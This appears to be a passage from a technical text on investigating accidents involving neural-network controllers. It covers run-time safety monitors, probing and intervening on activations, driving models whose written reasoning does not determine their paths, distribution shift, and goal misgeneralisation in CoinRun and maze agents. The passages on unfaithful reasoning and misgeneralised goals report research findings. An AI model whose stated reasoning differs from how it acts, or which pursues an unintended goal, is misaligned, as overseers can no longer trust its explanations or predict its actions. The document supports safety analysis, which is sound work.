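Engineers can avoid relying on the network's interior by putting a conventional controller after it. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022) analyses a proposed flight test of this kind. A neural network flies a wingman aircraft into formation with a crewed lead aircraft. A separate monitor checks every command from the network and changes any that would bring the aircraft too close together or take the wingman out of the permitted airspace. A second monitor watches quantities such as airspeed and angle of attack, and a safety pilot on board can take over at any time.

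The first monitor works with explicit variables. It calculates the distance between the aircraft from their positions to the east, to the north and in altitude, and subtracts the minimum safe distance:

h = √( (E₁ − E₂)² + (N₁ − N₂)² + (U₁ − U₂)² ) − d

The aircraft are far enough apart as long as h is not negative. But an aircraft at the minimum distance may be approaching too fast to avoid a collision, so the monitor also limits how quickly h may shrink. This limit becomes stricter as h approaches zero. Among the commands that satisfy the limits, the monitor chooses the one closest to the network's.

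Suppose, for simplicity, that the monitor could set the closing speed directly and capped it at one tenth of the margin h per second. If the wingman is 300 metres east and 400 metres north of the lead at the same altitude, the distance is 500 metres. With a minimum of 150 metres, h is 350 metres, so the monitor allows a closing speed of up to 35 metres per second. If the network commands 50, the monitor reduces it to 35. At a distance of 200 metres, h is 50 metres and the limit is 5 metres per second.

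The STPA results show the contrast between the two controllers. For an unsafe command from the network, Hobbs and colleagues list a single possible cause, training that did not consider the safety constraints. The other entries for the network concern a component fault, missing data in the recorder and poor synchronisation. None of them identifies anything the network might have represented wrongly.

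The same analysis lists nine causes of an unsafe command from the monitor. An engineer could look up several of them in a log, such as a faulty position report, a wrongly entered safe distance or airspace boundary, or a speed sent in feet per second to a component that uses knots. Each cause leads to a specific requirement, such as checking whether a reported position is plausible given the earlier ones. Hobbs and colleagues explain that a conventional controller's process model might be some form of estimation and a pilot's might be a mental model, but they don't say what the neural network's would be.

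After a collision, an investigator could compare the monitor's value of h with the true distance. If the logged margin was 350 metres when the aircraft were almost touching, the monitor's process model was flawed, and the investigator would next examine the position reports. The investigator could establish this without deciding what the network represented. For a complete report, the investigator would still have to ask why the network gave a dangerous command, but could record the cause as a flaw in the network's rule until better evidence was available.

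The monitor receives the same position reports as the network, so it is not fully independent. A wrong report about the lead aircraft could make the network fly too close and also keep the monitor from correcting it. In the proposed test, the safety pilot provides a separate check by looking out of the window, but an uncrewed aircraft would need another source of information.

The monitor also enforces only the constraints its designers gave it. Hobbs and colleagues leave outside its scope the turbulent air behind the lead aircraft, which can cause the wingman to lose control. They propose to train the network with penalties for entering this air, and they ask the safety pilot to watch for it. If the wingman lost control there, the monitor's variables might all be correct, and the investigator would again have to explain the behaviour of a network without readable variables.

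## Evidence from inside the network

An investigator who has every activation from the moment of an accident still cannot tell from the numbers alone which of them, if any, represented a cyclist on the road or a lander's altitude. Researchers use probes to look for such representations, then alter the activations to test whether the network uses what the probes found.

### Reading a state with a probe

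A probe is a small model that researchers train to read a chosen quantity from a network's activations. The most common kind, a linear probe, multiplies each activation by a weight and adds a constant:

score = w₁ · h₁ + w₂ · h₂ + … + b

Suppose a probe for "cyclist ahead" reads two activations, with weights 1.2 and −0.8 and the constant −1. If the activations are 2 and 0.5, the score is 2.4 − 0.4 − 1 = 1, and a positive score means "cyclist". Real probes read hundreds or thousands of activations. For a driving network, the procedure is roughly this:

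1. Choose a quantity, such as whether a cyclist is within 20 metres, and label many recorded frames with its true value. The labels must come from outside the network, for instance from human annotators or a simulator.
2. Run the network on these frames and save the activations of one layer. The network's own weights do not change.
3. Train the probe on some of the frames and test it on the rest.
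4. Repeat this for the other layers, because a network may represent a quantity only partway through its calculation.

Two frames a tenth of a second apart are nearly identical, so a probe can do well on a test frame by having seen its neighbour during training. *MotionMEM* (2026), which probes a robot policy, avoids this by holding out whole episodes for testing. *Probing a Vision-Language-Action Model for Symbolic States* (2025) studies a network that turns images and a written instruction into movements. It trained 66 probes, two for each of the network's 33 layers, to read facts such as whether one object was behind another.

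### Probes that work out the answer themselves

A high score does not prove that the network represented the quantity, because a powerful enough probe could compute it independently. Such a probe could find the cyclist even in the raw pixels of a camera image, acting as another detector. John Hewitt and Percy Liang, in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), compare probes to craftspeople, whose results depend on their own skill as well as their materials.

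Their remedy is the control task. In their setting, a probe reads a word's part of speech from a language network. For the control task, the researcher gives every distinct word a random label, keeps that label wherever the word occurs, and trains the same kind of probe on these meaningless labels. The difference between the two results is the probe's selectivity:

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

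If the probe does almost as well on random labels, its score on the real task is weak evidence about the network. But low selectivity, meaning a small gap between the two scores, can also mislead. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that reached 74 percent on random labels, only about 20 points below its score on the real task, although other tests suggested that the probe learned little of the task itself. The paper questions the assumption that only the probe can learn random labels. A network that encodes which word it is reading makes random labels easier to learn.

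A control is most useful when it preserves the shortcut a probe might use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) probed language models for internal states that led to a correct answer. States from early in a text did so more often, so a probe could score well just by recognising the position. The researchers therefore shuffled the labels among states at the same position, and all 50 of the main probes did better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones. Similarly, if most of the cyclists in a driving dataset appeared on one street, an investigator could shuffle the labels among frames from that street to check that the probe was not merely recognising the street.

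### Changing an activation

Even a well-controlled probe shows only that the information is present, so researchers also intervene on the network. They add the direction that the probe has learned to the activations and let the remaining layers finish the calculation:

g′ = g + α · w

Here g is the original activations, w is the probe's weights for "cyclist ahead", and α is the strength of the change. If adding this direction makes the network brake on an empty road, and subtracting it stops the network from braking for a real cyclist, the network evidently uses the quantity. Researchers should also add random directions of the same size, because any large enough disturbance can change the output.

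A quantity should count as part of a network's process model only if it meets three conditions:

- Readable: an investigator can read it from the activations with a probe that beats suitable controls.
- Tracks the world: in ordinary operation, the reading follows the true state of the process.
- Used: changing it changes the action in the way its meaning predicts.

The last condition follows from the definition of a process model as information that a controller uses to choose control actions. The tracking condition has to refer to ordinary operation, not the moment of the accident, because otherwise a wrong value could never belong to a process model and process-model flaws could not exist. For example, a thermostat's stored temperature belongs to its process model because it normally follows the room's temperature, even when a lamp beside the sensor makes it wrong.

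| Result of the tests | What an investigator can conclude |
|---|---|
| The quantity meets all three conditions and was wrong at the accident | A process-model flaw, if the error helps to explain the action |
| The quantity meets all three conditions and was right at the accident | The control algorithm is the next place to look |
| The quantity is readable and tracks the world, but changing it has no effect | The information reached the network but is not part of its process model for this action |
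| No probe can read the quantity | The network may lack it, or may represent it in a form the probe cannot read |

### Board games

The best-known early use of these methods involved the board game Othello. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network to predict legal moves from lists of earlier moves, without giving it a picture of the board. Non-linear probes could read the contents of the 64 squares from the network's activations with high accuracy, but linear probes did poorly. When the researchers changed the activations to match a different board position, the predicted moves changed accordingly.

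The linear probes had failed because of their labels. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) found that the network represented squares as belonging to the player whose turn it was or to the opponent, rather than as black or white. Linear probes worked when the labels were "mine", "yours" and "empty". An accident investigator could make the same mistake by probing for the distance to a cyclist in metres if the network represented the time until the vehicle would reach the cyclist. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) found further evidence of board representations in seven families of models.

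Othello networks only predict moves, but *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a policy network that acts. It plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets on an eight-by-eight grid, and one bad push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The network is recurrent, and its designers gave it no explicit model of the game. Guez and colleagues introduced this type of network in 2019 and found that it behaved as if it planned ahead, solving more puzzles when it had extra time to compute before moving. Taufeeque and colleagues confirmed the effect of extra time in 2024. But learned rules of thumb might have produced the same behaviour.

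Bush and colleagues trained probes to predict, for each square, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. "Never" was a possible answer to both. The labels came from the agent's later moves. Each probe received only the 32 activations for its square and had 160 weights, so it had little capacity to solve the puzzle on its own. These probes far outperformed probes given the board directly. When the researchers made the agent wait for five steps, the decoded plans became more accurate with each round of computation.

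For the interventions, the researchers built puzzles that each had a short and a long solution. The agent normally chose the short one. The researchers added the direction for "never" to the squares along the short route and added a direction pointing along the long route, then counted how often the agent solved the puzzle the long way.

| Intervention | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
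| Agent's route, direction from the probe | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's route, random direction | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route, direction from the probe | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's route, random direction | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

Random directions often succeeded in about a third of the puzzles, so a success rate of 30 percent could not be interpreted without this comparison. The results from the trained probes are strong evidence that the agent uses the information they detect. In STAMP's terms, however, that information combines a forecast of the process with the agent's own plan. "This box will move left" forecasts how the process will change, which belongs in a process model, but it comes true only because the agent chooses to push the box. If the agent ruined a puzzle, the probe could show which push it had planned, but an investigator would still need to find out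 whether the agent had failed to represent the consequence or had represented it and pushed anyway.

### Good predictions from a poor model

Success at a task can be weak evidence that a network has an accurate internal model. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000. A program that picks a column at random, without tracking the board, makes a legal move in more than 99 percent of positions because columns are rarely full.

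In their main experiment, they trained networks on taxi journeys in Manhattan, each written as a list of turns ("north, north-east, east") between two intersections. The networks almost always proposed a legal turn, and a probe could read the current intersection in 91 to 99 percent of examples. But the networks often treated two routes to the same intersection differently, even though both should allow the same onward journeys. A map they reconstructed from one network's routes contained physically impossible streets.

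The weakness appeared when the researchers forced detours. Without detours, a network trained on shortest routes produced valid journeys 99 percent of the time. When they replaced one turn in a hundred with the legal turn the network rated lowest, the rate fell to 66 percent, and with one turn in ten, to 6 percent. A follow-up, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), trained a network on planetary orbits. The network predicted the orbits accurately, but the law of gravity implied by its force predictions made no sense.

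Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (*World Modeling in Transformers*, 2026) re-examined the most accurate taxi network, which Vafa and colleagues had trained on random journeys, and disputed the conclusion about its map. They could read 99.6 percent of the intersections from the network with at least 90 percent accuracy. They also edited the network's representation of its position to match a different intersection next to the destination. The network then chose the correct turn for the new position in 93 percent of 200 tests, compared with 8 percent when they used the directions of random intersections.

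Beckmann and colleagues attribute the illegal turns to the network losing track of its location, even though its map was good. Its signal for the current intersection weakened late in long journeys that were still far from their destination, a situation that made up only 0.1 percent of its ordinary experience. Signals for other intersections then interfered with the weakened one. When the researchers strengthened the correct signal, the share of journeys without an illegal turn rose from 91.5 to 97.3 percent.

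This is the difference between a wrong model of how the process can change and a wrong value for its current state. Both are process-model flaws, but they need different repairs, and the reconstructed map could not distinguish them. The taxi network trained on shortest routes may really have had a poor map, though, because only 12.7 percent of its intersections reached the same reading accuracy in the reanalysis. Vafa and colleagues' probe had scored 91 percent on that network, but that score is an average over examples, which can hide many intersections that the probe reads badly.

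In 24 percent of the illegal turns, the correct intersection still had the strongest signal, but weaker signals for wrong intersections together produced the turn. An accident investigator who recorded only the strongest signal would have reported that the network's estimate of its position was correct and blamed the control algorithm.

### Driving and robot policies

*What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (Jeon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) is the study closest to an accident investigation. It probes three networks: one that imitates recorded drivers, one that learned by trial and error in a simulator, and one that predicts the paths of several vehicles. The networks receive the positions of other vehicles instead of camera images, so the study does not cover perception errors. The probes read which of 64 grid squares another vehicle would occupy one to four seconds later.

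The researchers then looked at collisions in the simulator. In the imitating network, the signal for nearby vehicles was weak and spread out four, three and two seconds before impact, and became concentrated close to the car only in the last second, which they consider too late to avoid the crash. The trial-and-error network showed a similar pattern, but it crashed too rarely to provide enough cases for much of the grid. If the same pattern appeared in a single accident, it would resemble the late update of a process model in Thomas's account of interpretation. But the published pattern is an average over many collisions, and an individual crash may not follow it.

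Jeon and colleagues also changed the networks' predictions about another vehicle, for example by moving its predicted path into the car's way or by correcting a mistaken prediction. The car's planned path, which they read with a second probe, changed in 36 of 59 cases for the imitating network, 37 of 58 for the trial-and-error network and 40 of 64 for the path predictor. This supports the claim that the networks use the prediction, but the plan did not change in more than a third of cases. The experiment also does not fully establish that the networks use the prediction to choose the control action, because the researchers did not measure what the car did next.

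A network may also use a quantity in a way that does not fit what that quantity means. When Jeon and colleagues removed all other vehicles, the networks drove worse, even though an empty road should be easier. *Driving the Wrong Way* (2026) likewise found that learned correlations without a sensible causal basis often influence driving models.

Sparse autoencoders can help when an investigator does not know which quantity to look for. They break activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at a time, and people can then try to name each feature by looking at the situations that activate it. Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026) used this method in *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*. An add-on that used the features reduced the error in choosing a path by 3.44 percent. This suggests that the features carry useful information, but the add-on was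 a new component, so the result does not show that the original planner had used them.

Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Not in Control*, give the clearest example of information a network contains but barely uses. They gave robot policies a familiar scene and asked for a different object from the one the policies had learned to fetch there. In simulation, the four policies went for the old object in 86.5 to 98.3 percent of trials. Probes on the two policies examined internally could still identify the requested object from their internal states almost perfectly.

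Those probes read the part of the network that processes the instruction, where the object's name enters as text, so their high scores are not surprising. An investigator who relied on the probe alone would wrongly conclude that the robot had the right target and mishandled it at the last step. The results suggest a different repair, which is to train the robot on the same scene with different instructions so that the instruction has to determine the action.

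Probing a policy is also harder than probing a network that only predicts. Jeong, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis for Vision-Language-Action Models*, point out that a policy's representation affects its action, the action changes the physical state, and the new state changes the next representation. If an intervention makes a car brake slightly in one frame, every later frame changes. A recording does not contain those changed frames, so the investigator needs a simulator to learn whether the braking would have prevented the collision.

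### Models that write out their reasoning

Some recent driving models write a sentence or more, such as "slow down for the pedestrian in the crosswalk", before they output a path. After a crash, an investigator has to test whether this text matches the scene and whether the driving model uses it to choose the path, even though it may look like a process model.

Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, tested four such models. They edited a model's text, let it continue from the edited version, and measured how far its driving path moved. They subtracted the effect of a paraphrase to exclude sensitivity to wording, and expressed the results as a share of the change caused by blanking the cameras.

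In two of the models, AutoVLA and ORION, edits that changed the meaning moved the path by only about 3 percent of that amount on average. Deleting the text or replacing it with meaningless filler moved it by about 16 percent. Changes in meaning had more effect on Alpamayo-1.5, at 14 to 19 percent.

The researchers also checked whether the unedited text matched the path. They took scenes in which a model had written that it would move left or right and recorded which side the path ended on.

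| Model | Paths that ended on the stated side |
|---|---|
| AutoVLA, first dataset | 187 of 202 (93%) |
| AutoVLA, second dataset | 66 of 74 (89%) |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 71 of 155 (46%) |
| Alpamayo-R1, an earlier version | 59 of 121 (49%) |

The Alpamayo models did no better than chance. The measure may be somewhat too strict, because a car that moves left around a parked truck and then returns to its lane could end up on either side. AutoVLA's result is more informative because its text usually matched its path, yet changing the text's meaning had little effect on the path. Text and path probably agree because both depend on the same inputs, so their agreement is not evidence that one caused the other.

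In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) argue formally that if a model acts through its reasoning, its text, observations and action must be consistent, but that a model can also produce consistent text while computing its action another way. They distinguish functional reasoning, which improves performance, from faithful reasoning, which reflects how the model arrived at its action. When they compared two versions of Alpamayo on 200 samples, further training had often improved the path even where the reasoning stayed the same or got worse.

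The other route may be quite simple. Song, Huai and colleagues (2025), in *More Than Meets the Eye?*, trained driving models with and without particular inputs. A model with camera images and written reasoning scored 92.4 out of 100 in a driving test over three seconds. A model with neither scored 92.5, because it could extrapolate from a description of the car's speed, recent movement and route. A model with the images and reasoning but without this description scored 79.2. The researchers also mirrored the recorded movement, turning a leftward drift into a rightward one. In every sample they inspected from one model, the written reasoning still supported the correct direction, but the path went the other way.

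Song and colleagues conclude that the reasoning is a by-product of training and does not cause the plan. That may be too general, since Alpamayo-1.5 does respond to the meaning of its text and their driving test covered only a few seconds. But it would be unsafe to assume that any model's reasoning causes its plan without testing that model.

The text can still be evidence of what information reached the model. When Manalu and colleagues erased an object from the camera images, the new text no longer mentioned it. So if a crash log contains "pedestrian in the crosswalk", the pedestrian was probably detectable in the model's input, and missing feedback is a less likely explanation. However, the text does not show that the part of the model that chose the path used this information. If the car did not slow down, an investigator should not say that the controller registered the pedestrian and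 decided to continue, unless edits to the text show that the path depends on the text.

### What an investigator needs

All these methods require the network's weights. Manalu and colleagues ran their four models from publicly released weights and had to exclude three others because their design had no suitable place to edit the reasoning. An investigator without access to a commercial system's weights can at most vary its inputs, so the ambiguities of behavioural evidence remain.

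The investigator also needs the complete input, because the camera recording may not contain what mattered most. Song and colleagues' models, for example, relied mainly on the description of the car's own movement. For a recurrent network, the investigator needs all the inputs since its memory was last reset, or a copy of the memory itself. Replaying the log is useful only if it reproduces the original action, and some models choose among possible paths partly at random. For those models, the log must include the random seed, the number that makes the choice repeatable.

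A probe is also fitted to one version of a network. In the taxi networks, the position was best read from layer 18 in the large model and layer 40 in a narrower one. Jiang and colleagues found that additional training on robot tasks changed a policy's internal representations from being grouped mainly by object to being grouped mainly by scene. If a manufacturer has updated the software since the accident, probing the current version may not give reliable information about the old one. Developers could reduce this problem by running probes during operation and logging the readings. *Progress Probes P²* (2026) already uses linear probes to monitor a robot policy as it works.

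The hardest problem is that researchers train probes mostly on data from ordinary conditions, while accidents usually happen in unusual ones. If a probe outputs "no cyclist" just before a crash, the network may have failed to represent the cyclist, or the probe may have missed the representation. Suppose both explanations seemed equally likely beforehand, and the probe always outputs "no cyclist" when the representation is absent. If the probe misses an existing representation 2 percent of the time, the probability that the network failed to represent the cyclist is 1/(1 + 0.02), or about 98 percent. If the unusual conditions raise the miss rate to 40 percent, the probability falls to 1/(1 + 0.4), or about 71 percent.

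Nobody can measure that miss rate directly, because the labels record what was on the road, not what the network represented. An investigator can at least test the probe under conditions close to those of the accident, such as simulated scenes with the same low sun and a cyclist at various distances. If the probe works there but reads "no cyclist" for the accident itself, it becomes more likely that the network failed to represent the cyclist.

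The investigator can also add the direction for "cyclist ahead" to the activations from the accident and see whether the network brakes. If it does, while random directions of the same size have no effect, a missing or weak representation would explain the failure. The test doesn't distinguish between the two, because the added direction would make up for either. If the network still doesn't brake, the investigator should try the same change on ordinary frames of an empty road. If the network brakes there, something else in the accident scene probably kept it from braking, and a missing representation of the cyclist isn't enough to explain the failure.

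## Distribution shift

A distribution shift is a difference between the conditions in which a network was trained and those in which it is used. Such a shift can make networks fail, as well as the probes that read them. If a car crashes on a kind of road that was missing from its training data, an analyst who blames the shift still has to show what it made wrong in the controller. The shift alone doesn't establish a process-model flaw, which is a mismatch between the controller's model and the actual state of the process at a particular moment.

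### Covariate shift and concept shift

Let x be a network's input and y the right answer for that input. For example, y might be an object's class for a perception network, or the distance a car needs to stop for a network that helps it brake. P(x) describes how often each input occurs, and P(y|x) describes how probable each answer is for a given input.

- In a covariate shift, P(x) changes but P(y|x) stays the same. The network receives different inputs, but each input still has the same right answer.
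- In a concept shift, P(y|x) changes. An input that also occurred in training now has a different right answer.

*The Distribution Shift Problem in Transportation Networks using Reinforcement Learning and AI* (2025) illustrates covariate shift and concept shift with a network that controls traffic lights and receives the number of vehicles in each lane. If traffic becomes heavier, the network receives counts that were rare in training, which is a covariate shift. If the same counts are now followed by very different traffic over the next few minutes, that is a concept shift. In this example, the concept shift is a change in how the process evolves, which Leveson includes in a process model.

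Concept shift is not well defined for inputs that never occurred in training. Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, point out that the training distribution determines P(y|x) only for inputs it contains. If a network has only received images of dry roads, we can't determine from the training data whether the right answer for an image of ice has changed since training.

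Chen and Xia propose a measure that avoids this problem. They pair inputs from operation with training inputs, mostly similar ones, and compare the right answers within each pair. An image of an icy road might be paired with one of a wet road, and the difference between their stopping distances would count towards the concept shift. They also derive a limit on the network's average error, which has roughly this form:

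error in operation ≤ error in training + A · covariate shift + B · concept shift

A and B depend on how sharply the network's output and the penalty for errors can change. The limit is useful for deciding whether to deploy a network somewhere new, but it applies to the average error, which can be small even when the error is very large on the icy bridge where a car crashed.

### When a shift becomes a process-model flaw

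A distribution shift is a difference between the world and the training data, and it may never affect what the car does. Like a wrong label, it leads to a process-model flaw only if the controller uses information that no longer matches the process and the mismatch helps explain an unsafe control action. The information may be about the process's current state or how the process changes.

Suppose a car has a network that predicts its stopping distance from camera images and the car's speed. Conventional code applies the brakes fully when the distance to a stationary obstacle falls to the predicted value. The developers trained the network on dry asphalt, and it has in effect learned the formula

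d = v² / (2μg)

where v is the speed, g is the acceleration due to gravity (9.81 m/s²) and μ is the friction coefficient, which describes the grip between tyres and road. With μ = 0.7, a car travelling at 15 metres per second needs about 16 metres to stop. On ice with μ = 0.2, it needs about 57 metres.

The car now approaches a broken-down lorry on an icy road at 15 metres per second. The software detects the lorry, classifies it correctly and measures its distance accurately, so an investigator who checked only the object list would find no error. But the software predicts a stopping distance of 16 metres when the car needs 57. The car brakes 16 metres from the lorry and hits it at nearly 13 metres per second. The unsafe control action is the late brake command, and the process-model flaw is the predicted stopping distance, which is an error in the controller's model of the dynamics.

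The investigator can establish the flaw even if no weight in the network contains the number 0.7, because the network outputs a stopping distance and the code uses it. If a policy network went directly from images to braking, the investigator would need a probe and an intervention to do so.

A shift can also produce a mismatch without causing an unsafe action. On an unusually rough surface with μ = 0.9, the car needs only about 13 metres to stop. The model's dynamics are still wrong, but the error makes the car brake more than 3 metres earlier than necessary.

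The same flaw can arise without any distribution shift. Suppose one training image in 10,000 shows an icy road, and the car later encounters ice just as often. The network may have learned almost nothing about ice, because errors on icy roads barely affected the average training error, and the car could crash on ice as a result. An analyst should therefore treat distribution shift as one possible reason for a process-model flaw and check the training data for evidence of it.

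### Visible and invisible ice

If the ice is visible, the camera image differs from those in the training data. A road that looked like this always required 57 metres, so an engineer would call this a covariate shift. The image contained the necessary information, but the network misinterpreted it. The developers could train the network on icy roads, or the operator could keep the car off them.

If a thin, clear layer of ice makes the road look like ordinary asphalt, the image matches many from training, but the right answer is now 57 metres instead of 16. This is a concept shift, and more images won't solve the problem. Suppose one in ten roads that look like this on winter nights is icy. A network trained to minimise the squared error would predict the average, about 20 metres. That is more than the car needs on asphalt, but on ice it would still hit the lorry at about 12 metres per second.

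The process model is wrong here too, but because the car lacks feedback. It needs another source of information, such as a thermometer or a wheel-slip sensor. Until it has one, its software can allow for both possibilities by driving more slowly. At 8 metres per second, the car stops within about 16 metres even on ice.

The car may also have had earlier evidence of the ice. Suppose it braked hard at a junction two minutes before the crash and slowed by only 2 metres per second every second, instead of the 7 it would manage on dry asphalt. If the software did not use this measurement, the process model was wrong because the software failed to update it.

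| Ice | Predicted distance | Shift | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible | 16 m | Covariate | Process model: the network misinterpreted an adequate image |
| Invisible, with no other sign of it | 16 m | Concept | Process model: the necessary feedback did not exist |
| Invisible, but the car had braked poorly at a junction | 16 m | Concept, if the image is the only input | Process model: the software did not update it |
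| Visible | 57 m, but the car braked at 16 m | Covariate | Control algorithm: the code did not use a correct prediction |

The type of shift depends on what counts as the input. If engineers add a thermometer, the freezing road no longer produces the same input as a warm one, and the concept shift becomes a covariate shift. An accident report should therefore state which inputs the network received and what the right answer was. Engineers can't tell from the name of the shift alone whether they need more training data or another sensor.

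### Rival classifications and Ariane 5

A distribution shift could fit in several other places in Leveson's classification of accident causes. One possibility is that the process model was wrong from the beginning, as when a company trains a car's network only on dry roads and then sells the car for winter use. More precisely, the network's model was incomplete from the beginning, meaning that it didn't define suitable behaviour for every process state or disturbance. Leveson calls incompleteness the most common form of inconsistency. She defines a correct process model as one that is consistent with the current state of the process and with the models of other controllers, so the network's model was correct on dry asphalt and became incorrect on ice.

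Leveson also notes that a control algorithm can become unsafe when the process changes. Suppose the network correctly predicts a stopping distance of 57 metres on ice, but the code only checks for obstacles within 40 metres. That range was ample on dry roads at 15 metres per second, but on ice the car reacts too late. The analyst should record this as a flaw in the control algorithm, which retraining the network would not fix.

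An "out-of-range disturbance" in Leveson's scheme acts on the controlled process itself. This would fit a car that starts braking on dry asphalt 16 metres from the lorry and runs onto a hidden patch of ice halfway. The car would hit the lorry at about 9 metres per second, although the brake command suited the road when the car gave it. The classification is less convincing when the whole road is icy, because it can make the weather look like the cause and distract from why the car was driving there. If the developers had set a minimum friction of 0.5, for example, somebody or something should have enforced that limit.

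The fourth possibility is asynchronous evolution, a term Leveson takes from Jacques Leplat. One part of a system changes without the necessary changes in other parts. For example, an operator might extend a taxi service from a warm city to a cold one without retraining the braking network. Deterioration counts as change, so the term would also cover a car whose tyres had worn smooth while its predicted stopping distance stayed the same.

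Leveson's example is the first flight of the European rocket Ariane 5 in 1996. Its engineers reused Ariane 4's inertial reference software, which calculated the rocket's position and movement. But Ariane 5 followed a different trajectory and gained horizontal speed much faster, so a value in the software exceeded the permitted range. The software sent an error message, which the attitude control software read as flight data. The onboard computer then gave an unsafe command to the engine nozzles, and the rocket was lost shortly after launch.

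Leveson uses this accident to illustrate two causes. The unchanged inertial software illustrates asynchronous evolution, and the misread error message illustrates a process model that became wrong because feedback was processed incorrectly. The two findings are compatible because they concern different controllers. A report on the taxi could likewise record a process-model flaw in the braking software and asynchronous evolution in the company's control of where the taxi operated.

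A shift in inputs can also make conventional software fail, as it did in the Ariane 5 accident. The inertial software's calculation had not changed, but it received values outside the range its designers had assumed, much as in a covariate shift. Engineers could have found that range by examining the code. A network has no equivalent line of code, so its developers may only be able to infer its limits from the training data and tests.

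Leveson therefore requires engineers to record the assumptions behind a safety analysis in a form others can retrieve later. In her example, pacemaker designers assumed that patients would be adults lying quietly in a doctor's office while the device was programmed. When doctors began to use pacemakers in children, engineers had to revisit the analysis. For the braking network, the record should include the surfaces, temperatures and speeds in the training data, and the operator should compare it with conditions in each new city. If no such record exists, an accident report can identify its absence as a flaw in the developers' control loop.

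### Correct information and the wrong goal

A network can also fail after a shift even when its information about the process is correct. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two kinds of failure in new conditions. In a capability failure, an agent no longer does anything sensible. In goal misgeneralisation, it keeps its skills but acts as if it had a goal its developers did not intend.

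Their best-known experiment uses CoinRun, a video game in which the agent starts on the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and receives a reward for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the agent generally ignored it and continued skilfully to the end. A later paper, *CoinRun* (2023), reports on a similar agent trained on 100,000 levels. This agent collected a moved coin in 59 percent of test levels, but a program that only moved and jumped to the right at random collected it in 55.5 percent. The agent evidently got most of its coins because they lay in its path.

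These results don't show that the network represented the coin's position, since an agent with no information about the coin would behave in much the same way. Langosco and colleagues also examined the critic, the part of the training system that estimates future reward. Across 950 images, its estimates were highest near the end of the level, and a visible coin made no discernible difference. The critic gave its highest value to positions just before the wall at the end, but when the researchers let the agent pass through that wall, it did so in all 114 cases, so the agent and its critic had learned different substitutes for the coin.

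The evidence is better for another of their networks, which moves a mouse through a maze to a piece of cheese. In training, the cheese was always near the top right corner, and the mouse later often went to that corner when the cheese was somewhere else. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) found that 11 of the 128 channels in one layer tracked the cheese. Each channel is a grid of activations that corresponds roughly to the layout of the maze.

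They replaced these activations with ones from other mazes. The most likely move at a decision point changed in 40 percent of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, but in only 11 percent when it was in the same place. Raising a single activation out of 32,768 often sent the mouse towards the corresponding part of the maze.

The channels thus largely meet the three conditions for belonging to a process model. If they show the cheese correctly and the mouse still goes to the corner, the process model is right about the cheese, and an analyst should look for the flaw in how the network chooses its moves. Mini and colleagues found that where the mouse went depended on the maze. In 82 percent of mazes, a statistical model using three distances, such as the one from the decision point to the cheese, correctly predicted whether the mouse would reach the cheese. Always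 predicting that the mouse would reach it was correct in 71 percent.

STAMP treats the goal as a separate condition for control, but Leveson and Thomas's four sources of unsafe control actions do not include a wrong goal. The closest is an inadequate control algorithm, and the report should add that the network's behaviour fits a different goal. In this case, the developers specified the right reward but made the mistake of using training mazes in which going to the cheese and going to the corner earned nearly the same reward.

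A simple rule such as "move right" would also explain the behaviour in CoinRun, so the word "goal" still needs some support. Langosco and colleagues propose comparing the probability of an agent's path if the agent is pursuing some goal with the path's probability under an arbitrary fixed policy. In a small grid world, they calculated a probability of more than 99.9 percent that an agent heading for the old target was pursuing a goal, and about 7 percent for an agent whose skills had failed. They acknowledge that the calculation depends on assumptions about which goals are likely and quickly becomes impractical as environments get larger.

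Training on more varied examples can prevent much of the problem. In the original experiment, agents learned to go to the coin far more reliably when it was randomly placed in as few as 2 percent of training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) spread the coins over the last fifth of the level and found that the agent could then reach coins anywhere.

Another remedy is to change what training optimises. Suppose one level in 10,000 has its coin in an unusual place, and a coin is worth 10 points. An agent that ignores the coin in that level loses only 0.001 points on average, so ordinary training barely penalises it. Regret is the difference between the best possible score and the agent's own, and in that level it is 10 points. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves that goal misgeneralisation can occur when training approximately maximises the average score,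 but not when it minimises the largest expected regret. In experiments, regret-based methods were more robust, although they did not always reach that minimum.

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, show why an investigator should ask for a network's whole training history. They trained 108 agents to seek objects of particular shapes and colours in mazes, most of them in two stages with different targets. They then tested the agents on pairs of objects that had not appeared together in training. A single score for each object predicted with almost 90 percent accuracy which of a pair an agent would reach more often, so the agents' choices were fairly consistent. Preferences from the first stage persisted after the second, even for features that the second target didn't have.

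Shape usually affected these agents' choices more than colour. But when Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to seek a yellow line, it later chose a yellow gem over a red line in 89 percent of cases. An investigator can't rely on a general rule about which feature a network will follow, so they have to test the network involved in the accident.

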